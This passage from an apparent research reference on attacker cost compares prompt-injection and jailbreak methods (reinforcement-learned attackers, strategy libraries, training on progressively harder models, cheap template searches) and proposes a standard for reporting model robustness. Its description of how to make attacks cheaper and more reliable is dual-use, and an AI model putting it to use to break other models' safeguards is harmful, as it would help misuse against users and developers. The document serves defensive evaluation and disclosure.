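| Search over ten handwritten strategies | 21% | 114 | 544 |
| PISmith, one try | 87% | 10 | 11 |

PISmith has the highest success rate. It also has the lowest cost per success, but only because its training cost is spread over many cases. By the break-even formula, it becomes cheaper than PAIR after about 63 cases and cheaper than the template after about 1,300. An attacker with ten targets would be better off with the template, if a 7% success rate is enough.

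The comparison puts PAIR and TAP at a disadvantage because they used the same 4-billion-parameter model as PISmith but without any training. Yin, Geng and colleagues conclude that search is both weaker and more expensive than reinforcement learning. Results from Nasr and colleagues suggest the narrower conclusion that search is weak when the attacker is small and untrained. PISmith also had human help, since its attacker model's instructions for these tasks already describe a strategy for disguising the planted instruction.

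The ranking is quite different without any defense. On an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the combined template succeeded 85% of the time in a single try, ahead of PAIR and TAP at 68%. But behind the Data Sentinel filter, it succeeded only 12% of the time, while the bare instruction with no tricks succeeded 26% of the time. The bare instruction also did better than the template behind three other filters. All four filters have probably learned to recognize the template's familiar wording.

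Wang and colleagues try to get the benefits of training without its cost. Their system, PIMiner, uses Claude Opus 4.7 to attack practice scenarios and compile what worked into a library of strategies. It then makes at most ten attempts at each new scenario. Practice took at most 1,600 queries (eight combinations of model and test set, 20 scenarios each, ten attempts) and cost about $20 in fees for the target models. Wang and colleagues estimate that 10,000 queries of reinforcement learning against a model like GPT-5 would cost more than $100. Neither figure includes the cost of running the attacker. PIMiner's attacker, Claude Opus 4.7 at a high reasoning setting, costs money even on a subscription.

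On AgentDojo, PIMiner succeeded within ten queries on 87% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53% with GPT-5.1 and 40% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It succeeded on one of 30 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.5. In a second test, built from a public contest, PIMiner's first attempt worked on 6 of 21 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while human attempts in that contest succeeded 1% of the time on average. That average includes beginners and people trying wild ideas, so it is a poor measure of the best humans. The comparison does show that a library of earlier results helps on the first attempt, which may be the only one an attacker gets.

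Search can also be expensive when it covers every combination of tasks. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) describes a search for the best template for each task in AgentDojo's office setting, which used about 184 million tokens. A lighter version that started from 78 existing templates used 63 million tokens, with similar results. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, the two searches would cost about $184 and $63 before any real attack emails are sent.

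### Rehearsing on easier models

A search can fail on the newest models because it never finds a first success to build on. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) attacked two sizes of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, on AgentDyn, a set of 560 more realistic agent scenarios. When PISmith was trained directly against either model, it succeeded on none of the scenarios, so its reinforcement learning had no successful attacks to learn from.

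The solution was to train the attacker on progressively harder targets, first GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna and finally GPT-5.6 Terra. The trained attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 94% of scenarios against Luna and 45% against Terra. An attacker trained only on GPT-5 nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra, and further training against Terra raised its success rate to only 1.6% within ten attempts. An attacker that had also trained on Luna started at 1.9% per attempt against Terra, which was enough to learn from.

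The paper doesn't report the total number of queries. If each stage used PISmith's published settings (15 prompts per task and ten passes) on the 180 training tasks, one stage would take 27,000 queries and three would take 81,000. Yin, Jin and colleagues couldn't afford a further stage against Sol, the most robust GPT-5.6 model. Without any training on Sol, their attacker succeeded against it on 7% of scenarios in ten attempts.

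The same attacker also worked on models it had never queried, which matters most when an attacker can make few live attempts. On GPT-6 Luna, where a standard template never succeeded, 21% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 47% of scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and all scenarios equally hard, that figure would have been 91%. Extra live attempts therefore help much less than the single-attempt rate suggests, because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

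These averages somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the test includes the group of tasks used in training. With ten attempts against GPT-6 Luna, the attacker succeeded on 80% of scenarios in that group, 47% in a second group and 15% in a third. The attacker model also receives the user's exact request each time, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually has to guess what the visitor has asked their assistant to do.

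An attacker trained against one version of a model can still succeed against the next. After additional training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 82% of scenarios with that version and 74% with version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injection. The cost of training can therefore be spread over several versions of a model as well as over many victims.

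### Where a template is enough

A template suits an attacker who doesn't care which victims fall for it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) uses reusable templates to represent such an attacker, who can spread an instruction widely with little effort per target. Its templates went through at most three rounds of refinement on a handful of cases and then stayed the same for 1,896 test instances. Known templates succeed 20% to 85% of the time on undefended or older models, so this attacker has little reason to run a search against them.

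An attack that scores zero in these tests could still work when sent to many people. If 560 scenarios behave like random draws, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. A template that works once in 10,000 tries would look useless in every test described here, but it would succeed against about ten people in a mailing to 100,000.

Search and training help an attacker most when the attacker wants one particular victim, the model resists familiar wording, and a copy is available for practice. The clearest cases are GPT-5 Mini among the older models, where attack success rose from 0% to 75%, and GPT-6 Luna among the newer ones. But the tests on the newest models included only one well-known template, the kind that developers are most likely to have trained against. They included no evolutionary search with a strong attacker model. Nobody tested whether a text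 that worked for the trained attacker also works when sent unchanged to other users, which would show whether each victim needs a new attack or whether one long round of practice can produce a template that is easy to reuse.

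## What does human expertise cost, and what does it buy?

Query counts, computing bills and the prizes in the prompt injection contest don't measure the time people spend on an attack. A July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, comes closer to isolating what an expert contributes. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares the results when a program randomly combined jailbreak building blocks that FAR.AI had collected with the results when an experienced red-teamer used judgment to combine them.

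### The same parts, chosen by chance or by an expert

Of the 67 building blocks, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 change how the request is presented or add a fixed follow-up message. The blocks combine in more than 100 million valid ways. The program picked 1,000 combinations and the red-teamer picked 500. Both had to cover the 23 core blocks about evenly, so the red-teamer couldn't build every prompt around one favorite. None of the prompts changed in response to a model's answers, so all 1,500 behave like templates, including those the program assembled.

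FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. It first sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 gave harmful answers to none of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Grok 4.5 to 15. Requests that work without a jailbreak are therefore too rare to distort the results much, unlike in many other test sets.

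Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests from each domain. If a combination succeeded on at least four in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72 of the domain's requests. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model and probably lost few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it.

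The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per candidate, the expert did about 12 times better than chance on Grok and 26 times better on Gemini. On the other two models, expertise gave no advantage. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted all 1,500 combinations.

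The expert's advantage came largely from leaving out blocks that had almost no effect or made success less likely, which the random combinations often included. Both methods also tended to do well and badly in the same places. Across the ten pairings of a domain with Grok or Gemini, the rank correlation between the two methods' success rates was 0.93. FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and didn't uncover new ones.

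If that is right, a program might be able to replace much of this expertise. The random test already shows which blocks raise or lower success, so a second round could drop the ones that lower it, much as the bandit algorithms that Shukla and colleagues tested learn to favor good jailbreaks. FAR.AI didn't try this. The result also depends on a single red-teamer, and another might have chosen better or worse.

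Biology was the best-defended domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak there on any model. Expert choice found ten there on Grok 4.3 but none on the later Grok 4.5, although the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Filters outside the model may explain much of this. When FAR.AI sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, the services that run Grok and Gemini blocked more than 80% of them before the model wrote anything. In the radiological, explosives and cyber domains, these services blocked at most about 8% of requests.

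### A strict judge

The judge consisted of three scorers built on GPT-5.4 mini. They rated how fully a response complied, how relevant it was to the original request, and how much of a prepared checklist of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as a success if the response scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

Five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labeled 600 responses by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 516, or 86%. Reviewers then relabeled the 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. They sided with the judge on 18, which raised agreement to 89%. The reviewers relabeled only disagreements, so they couldn't catch cases where a labeler and the judge had made the same mistake.

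The judge's low rate of false positives came at the price of missing 23.6% of real successes. That makes the 75% bar much higher than it looks. If r is a jailbreak's true success rate, the average error rates give:

```
0.764 × r + 0.023 × (1 - r) = 0.75,   so r = 0.98
```

A jailbreak would have to work on 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of good defenses than the lack of them in other domains.

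The true handicap may be smaller, because FAR.AI balanced most of its labeled sample between apparent successes and failures, and because the judge may miss fewer successes when a strong jailbreak produces long, detailed answers. Candidates can meet the threshold, as the ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Two prices for the same search

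FAR.AI's headline price is the average amount spent on random search per universal jailbreak found, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These averages imply total spending of roughly $3,650 for the 63 Grok jailbreaks and $5,000 for the 18 Gemini jailbreaks, or $3.65 and $5 per candidate.

On FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and none worked on Grok in biology. The results therefore don't support the statement in the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain.

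An average over dozens of jailbreaks may also not be what an attacker who needs only one would pay. FAR.AI therefore calculates a second price, for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time, in random order, and stops at the first one that proves reliable:

```
cost = price per attempt
     × attempts per candidate
     × candidates tried
     × redundancy factor
```

The price per attempt depends on the number of tokens and the provider's rates. To screen each candidate, the attacker makes eight attempts, drops the candidate if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise continues to a total of 103. If a share s of candidates passes the screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95s attempts per candidate. The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both steps.

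Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, 5% pass both steps, and the redundancy factor is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 20 candidates on average, so the cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 20 × 1.5 = $10.50.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size formula. FAR.AI wanted a test that would wrongly accept a jailbreak with a 75% success rate at most 5% of the time, while accepting one with an 85% success rate at least 80% of the time:

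```
n = ((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 103
```

Such a test would require about 85 successes out of 103. FAR.AI's cost formula requires only 78, so a jailbreak with a true rate of 75% would pass almost half the time. A discount that FAR.AI applies to weaker candidates lowers this to a little over a third, still far above 5%. The 103 attempts are hypothetical. The real test had only 72 requests per domain, and FAR.AI calculated each candidate's chance of passing from its measured success rate.

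Screening saves the attacker a lot. The table shows the second price with and without screening. It omits biology because random search found nothing there.

| Domain | Grok, screened | Grok, unscreened | Gemini, screened | Gemini, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
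| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

An attacker who skips the screen pays five to eleven times as much. A single screening attempt achieves most of the saving, but screening with more than about five attempts starts to cost more than it saves.

The two methods rank Grok's domains differently. Cyber is the cheapest to jailbreak by the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but the most expensive of the four domains in the table by the second method. Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini under both methods and all the settings FAR.AI tried, so the ranking of models is much more reliable than any particular dollar figure.

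The redundancy factor is the most debatable part of the formula. FAR.AI argues that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. To measure the similarity of two candidates, FAR.AI divides the number of blocks they share by the number of distinct blocks found in either, ignoring blocks that every candidate uses. If ten equally good jailbreaks each have a similarity of one-third to every other, they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 1/3) = 2.5 distinct jailbreaks, and the price goes up fourfold.

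If an attacker tries candidates in random order, finding the first of ten working candidates in a pool of 1,000 takes the same time on average whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters to a developer, since one patch may stop all ten. The factor therefore makes more sense as a measure of how long a weakness will last than as part of the effort needed for a first success.

### What does $14,200 mean?

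For Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology domain on the other two models, FAR.AI gives only a lower bound on the price, about $14,200. It calculates this bound with the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, so a random search would need to try at least 333 combinations on average to find one that works.

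The $14,200 bound works out to about $43 for each of the 333 candidates. The actual random search cost $3.65 per candidate on Grok and $5 on Gemini to cover all five domains. The bound seems to include 103 attempts on nearly every candidate, because it is $14,200 both with and without the screen. Dropping each candidate after eight attempts would lower it to roughly $1,100. The published bound is also identical for all four models, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt.

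Whatever the correct amount, the bound is on the average cost of one kind of search, in which the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations of these 67 blocks at random. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. The bound also doesn't show that any combination works, and it doesn't limit the cost of other kinds of attack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI found nothing on that model, one of two where its search failed, but the results are compatible because FAR.AI tested only combinations of its own blocks. A buyer who took "more than $14,200" to be the price of breaking the model would have been misled.

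### When is the expert worth paying?

FAR.AI's prices leave out the red-teamer's time, but they can still be used to estimate how much that time could be worth, because an attacker who chooses better candidates has to test fewer of them.

On Grok, each random candidate cost $3.65 to test. If the expert's candidates cost the same and 77% of them work, the attacker pays about $4.75 per universal jailbreak instead of $58, a saving of $53. On Gemini, the price falls from $278 to about $11, a saving of $267. At an assumed wage of $100 per hour, an attacker who needs one jailbreak saves money only if the expert takes less than 32 minutes on Grok or 2 hours and 40 minutes on Gemini.

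This calculation assumes that the attacker already has the tools, doesn't care which domain the jailbreak works in, and would find working candidates at the same rate as FAR.AI did. It also slightly overstates the expert's advantage, because the expert's candidates pass the first stage more often and so need more testing. Adding the cost of the later stages for each successful candidate, in one domain only, lowers the savings to about $46 and $256.

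The result is similar at the second price. An expert can save at most the full cost of the random search, which is $102 to $581 depending on the model and domain. At $100 per hour, that would pay for one to six hours of the expert's work.

Expertise is worth far more to someone who wants many jailbreaks, such as a developer collecting examples to train a filter. If choosing the 500 combinations took ten hours, or $1,000, the expert would break even after 19 jailbreaks on Grok or 4 on Gemini. Matching the expert's totals by random search, at a constant price per jailbreak, would cost about $22,000 for the 385 on Grok and $64,000 for the 231 on Gemini. Testing the expert's 500 candidates on both models would cost roughly $10,000 if each successful one went through the later stages in a single domain, and more if some worked in several. The expert chose the combinations once for all the models,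 so the cost of that time is shared across them.

### Hours spent on stronger and weaker defenses

An expert who can invent new attacks and react to the model's answers may achieve more than one who can only combine existing parts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports how long expert red-teamers with this freedom took to find universal jailbreaks. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

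It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the older model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, and the model then complied with 98% of requests. Breaking the newer model took more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, which got it to comply with 89% of requests. At $100 per hour, the expert time cost about $17 for the older model and more than $700 for the newer one.

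The figures varied just as much among models available at about the same time. On one model, a universal jailbreak took 5 hours for biological requests but 10 minutes for others. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with 5 hours for a well-defended closed one. The figures for two recent models from different providers differed at least tenfold on the same kind of request.

The institute chose these few examples to show how uneven defenses are, so the times aren't averages. They are also specialists' times, and the institute expects that a beginner would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

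More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In the institute's comparison, scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness to attacks from a public contest. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

When safeguards are weak, spending more time on an attack does not raise its success rate. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, with three attacks. They estimated that the attacks took 15, 45 and 150 minutes of the attacker's time, which cost $25, $75 and $250 at $100 an hour, and the success rates were 100%, 99.6% and 99.6%. The cheapest attack was a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged. Its 15 minutes exclude the time the original author spent writing it.

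*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a more recent test with a similar outcome. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% when the same short text was added to each request.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, are at the other extreme. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a bounty program in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody won the full prize. At $100 per hour, the participants' time would have been worth at least $300,000.

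In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour. A bounty therefore shows what a developer was willing to pay for a success, which may be much less than the work was worth. The total hours also overstate what one skilled attacker would need, because they include the time of everyone who failed.

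### People with and without programs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people would do better to automate their attacks, which the hours above don't show. It uses records from Crucible, a website where people attack language models in puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal hidden text. The records cover 1,674 users, 30 puzzles and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025. The site confirms each solution with a signed token, so judge errors aren't a problem.

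Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used automation and 47.6% of those in which they worked only by hand. In most of the cases with automation, users also worked by hand. They solved 63% of these 187 mixed cases and 77% of the 160 purely automated ones.

The 22-point difference partly measures persistence. Mulla and colleagues started from rules that labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after three tries would therefore normally count as a manual failure, while someone persistent enough to send thousands of prompts would count as automated. People who can program an attack may also be better at attacking by hand. A fair test would randomly assign people to work with or without automation.

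The study also suggests that automation used many more queries, but its figures conflict. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual session. At 472.5 attempts each, the 868 automated sessions would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged at most about 72.

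On that assumption, manual work took about 50 attempts per solved case and automation about 260. These are rough estimates, because some manual sessions belong to mixed cases. Automation seems to have solved more puzzles but needed about five times as many attempts for each one. That is worthwhile when a person's time is expensive and queries are cheap, but not when the service bans suspicious accounts.

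Manual solutions were also faster. The median time from first attempt to solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight, though the paper gives it as 5.2. As Mulla and colleagues point out, people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so they used automation more on the harder ones. The times also exclude any programming done before the first attempt.

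An older study gives stronger evidence for human expertise. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had human red-teamers attack defended models over several turns of conversation. The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defenses for which automated attacks had reported single-digit success rates. But the automated attacks had only one turn, so the comparison doesn't separate human skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. The resulting dataset contains 2,912 prompts across 537 successful jailbreaks, or about five prompts per jailbreak, not counting failed conversations.

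### Attacks that react to the target

FAR.AI's red-teamer had to choose every combination in advance. *AI Security Leaderboard* deliberately leaves out attacks that change in response to the target, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. FAR.AI says these can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to level off, but that they cost much more because each needs its own search. FAR.AI could have afforded such searches for a handful of prompts, but not for its whole test.

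FAR.AI gives no price for them. In the red-team study described earlier, TAP succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, which is consistent with the remark, since none of FAR.AI's fixed combinations was universal on that model. But TAP writes new prompts for each request, so its successes show that an attacker can get individual answers, not that one search can produce a reusable jailbreak.

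## How should a robustness claim report attacker cost?

Some researchers think that a claim of robustness shouldn't depend on attacker cost. Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a defense can be broken. They follow a long tradition in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample resources. A defense may still rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is more than current technology can provide. A defense that a cluster of graphics cards can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

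This strictness is justified because even a large search can cost an attacker little. At $1 per GPU-hour, running a search on 64 GPUs for a day costs $1,536. If it finds a universal jailbreak that people use 10,000 times, the search adds about 15 cents per use. Small test budgets have also misled researchers. The defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong mostly because their developers tested them with fixed prompts or with generic searches that used little computation.

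Ehghaghi and colleagues think developers should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth to realistic attackers, even if perfect robustness is out of reach. One argument for this view is that nearly all current models fail a pass-or-fail test, so it can't distinguish between them. The model that the UK AI Security Institute broke in 10 minutes and the one that took more than seven hours would both fail.

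*AI Security Leaderboard* warns of a weakness in deterrence, which is that people who fail to jailbreak one model could look for another that will help them. FAR.AI's estimated attack costs differed more than a hundredfold between models, so raising the cost on the most robust model may send attackers to the least robust. Doing so still helps if the most robust model is also the most capable, because attackers then get worse assistance.

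### Two different claims

A developer who follows Nasr and colleagues tries to show that its testers cannot mount a successful attack, while one who follows Ehghaghi and colleagues tries to show that an attack costs at least a certain amount.

One successful attack refutes the first claim, however much effort it took. But the claim means little without a stated attack budget, because what testers "could mount" depends on how hard they tried. Even the evolutionary search run by Nasr and colleagues stopped at 800 queries per scenario, so its failures show only that 800 queries weren't enough for that search. They accept that a test can fail to break a defense but can't prove it robust.

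The second claim is harder to support. A single $50 attack proves that a model is cheap to break, but if testers try ten attacks and each costs more than $1,000, an eleventh might still cost $50. Testers can therefore establish a minimum cost only for the attacks they try. Encryption can offer a more general minimum because it rests on mathematical problems that researchers have studied for decades, but language models have no equivalent.

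A low attacker cost is therefore more conclusive than a high one. *AI Security Leaderboard* applies similar reasoning to its Minimal Standard, under which developers should protect their models against known and easily discovered jailbreaks. A model that fails this standard lacks state-of-the-art safeguards, but one that passes isn't necessarily secure.

One experiment can test both claims. Testers can give a tuned attack a generous cost limit, record its costs as it runs, and stop when its success rate levels off. The final success rate shows whether the attack broke the defense, and the earlier results show the attacker cost required. Nasr and colleagues suggest investigating how much more efficient strong attacks could become.

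If a defense costs $1,000 to break, people can still disagree about whether it is strong enough. That price would deter most people who want a chatbot to write an offensive joke, but not a criminal who expects to steal $50,000.

### What system cards report

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Some of Anthropic's cards come close to giving a curve of attack success against attacker budget for prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down results by the agent's environment, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on.

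In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, which lets it reason for longer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Two points don't show how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. An attack that reached 78% by the tenth attempt would be much more dangerous than one that reached it at the 190th, yet both could produce the same two figures. The 0% result also doesn't prove that the attack never works. If it came from 200 independent attempts in total, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% per attempt, or one success every 67 attempts.

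Later models did much better. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for computer use, down from 17.8%. In coding, the rate was 0.03% with standard thinking and 0.0% with extended thinking. Attackers breached only one of 148 browser environments. Companion notes, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, report that the success rate on an outside benchmark was 0.1% with one attempt and stayed near zero with 100.

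A success rate can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is reported. Digital Applied (2026) lists success rates for adaptive coding attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario, of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, Fable 5 is very robust. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and every attempt had the same independent chance, attackers would break about 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the share of scenarios broken is about 2% on the first reading and over 98% on the second.

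The summaries at the front of the cards are less specific. Anthropic describes the result for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as the best yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It doesn't give the hours or number of attempts behind that statement, which could rest on a week of work by one tester or a year of work by 50.

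OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides its jailbreak tests into static and multi-turn evaluations and covers prompt injection separately. A static test can show that a model resists known prompts, but not how much an attacker would gain by adapting them. Nasr and colleagues warn that defenses with near-zero success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Anthropic has moved further toward adaptive testing, and its Claude Sonnet 5 card includes tests against adaptive attackers in several environments and a live bug bounty.

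OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on threat modeling, which means deciding who might attack a system and how. Such a section is a natural place for a developer to state the attacker budget its tests assume.

Even a complete list of success rates by number of attempts would omit the attacker's other costs. For example, 200 tries with a public template and 200 tries by an attacker model that took a month to train would both count as 200 attempts.

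Company statements in the news tend to give even less detail. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a claim that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If the classifier always blocked the same requests, repeating a blocked request wouldn't help. The figure also covers only the technique that prompted the classifier.

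The model's name isn't enough to identify what the testers attacked. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its biological classifiers turned off, that rarely refused requests on a misuse test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio first got access on October 26 and received updated variants on November 6, so a claim about "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have been true of one variant and false of another within two weeks.

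### A proposed reporting standard

The standard in this section is this reference's own proposal. A robustness claim should include:

- **Target:** the exact model version, its safeguards and thinking setting, and the date of the test.
- **Access:** whether the attacker had text only, output scores or the weights, and how much the attacker knew about the defense.
- **Curve:** the success rate at every budget up to the limit, with the number of requests or scenarios.
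- **Separate costs:** target calls, attacker calls, tokens, dollars and human hours, without combining them into one total.
- **Fixed and marginal cost:** what developing the attack took, including failed ideas, and what each further request takes.
- **Two attacks on one budget:** a cheap baseline, and an adaptive attack that someone has tuned against this defense.
- **Judge error:** the error rates on single responses and their possible effect at the full budget.
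- **Failures:** the number of requests that outlasted the attack, each with a cost above the limit.

The template baseline shows whether the defense stops an attacker who makes little effort, and the adaptive attack shows what a determined attacker can do. If testers run out of templates before the baseline reaches its call budget, they can use the remaining calls on random variants of the same templates.

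Here is an invented example of a claim that covers most of these points:

> On September 1, 2026, we tested the model through its public interface with production safeguards on. Our strongest attack succeeded on 2 of 100 scenarios within 10 target calls, 6 within 50 and 9 within 200. Public templates and their random variants succeeded on 1 scenario within 200 calls. An expert who knew how the defense works spent 40 hours adapting the attack, and using the attacker model cost $300. We checked every success by hand.

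Readers can apply their own prices to this. At $100 per hour, the expert and the attacker model cost $4,300, or about $478 for each of the nine successes, excluding target calls. A reader concerned mainly with casual misuse can look at the templates instead.

### The form filled in for one result

He and colleagues already record two of the costs separately, which makes their work a good test of the form. This table applies the form to the hybrid attack they built and ran on GPT-5, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

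| Field | Published result |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5, released in August 2025 |
| Date of the test | Blank |
| Access | Text only |
| Success against budget | End point only: 85% within 20 target calls |
| Target calls | 7.2 per request on average |
| Attacker calls | 7.2 per request on average |
| Tokens | Blank, apart from a limit on each response |
| Dollars | Blank |
| Human hours | Blank |
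| Fixed cost | Blank |
| Cheap baselines | CodeAttack, 33% within 8 calls; BoN, 7% within 20 |
| Attack tuned against GPT-5's own safeguards | Blank |
| Judge error | GPT-4o as judge; error rate blank |
| Failures | 15 requests, each above 20 calls |

From the filled-in fields, a reader can calculate that the 85 successes averaged about five target calls each, since the 15 failures used 300 of the roughly 719 calls. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 77% to 91%.

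A reader can also put an upper limit on part of the missing dollar figure, the cost of GPT-5's responses. If GPT-5 had the 3,072-token limit that the researchers set for reasoning models, its responses came to at most about 22,000 tokens per request. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, they cost at most about 22 cents per request, or 26 cents per success. The prompts and the attacker model would add to this.

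The missing judge error rate could matter a lot. If a judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed responses, and its errors were independent, an attack that never worked could appear to succeed on 37% of requests within 20 calls. BoN made up to 20 attempts per request and scored only 7%, so on the same assumption the judge wrongly accepted at most about 0.4% of BoN's failed responses. If the judge was as accurate on the hybrid's responses, its errors explain little of the hybrid's 85%. A baseline that takes little effort to run can therefore help to check the judge as well as the defense.

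The fixed cost is the hardest figure to fill in. He and colleagues chose two of the hybrid's components after comparing 11 earlier attacks. Judging by their published averages, the eight attacks without a fixed set of templates made about 377,000 target calls on the HarmBench requests alone. Spread over 100 requests to GPT-5, that would be nearly 3,800 calls per request, compared with the 7.2 that the hybrid itself used. Counting all of those calls toward the hybrid would be too harsh, because the comparison had other purposes and an attacker who reads the paper can use its results without repeating it.

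The filled-in form supports the claim that GPT-5 did not withstand an attacker with 20 target calls on most of these requests. It does not establish a minimum number of calls for the 15 requests on which the attack failed, because an attack tuned against GPT-5's safeguards might have succeeded on them in fewer than 20.

### Practical objections

Prices change, so a dollar figure soon goes out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a price cut to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a faster mode at twice those rates. An attack that uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $16 in the normal mode and $32 in the fast one. The token counts stay the same, so the proposed standard calls for reporting them separately, which lets readers recalculate the price at any time.

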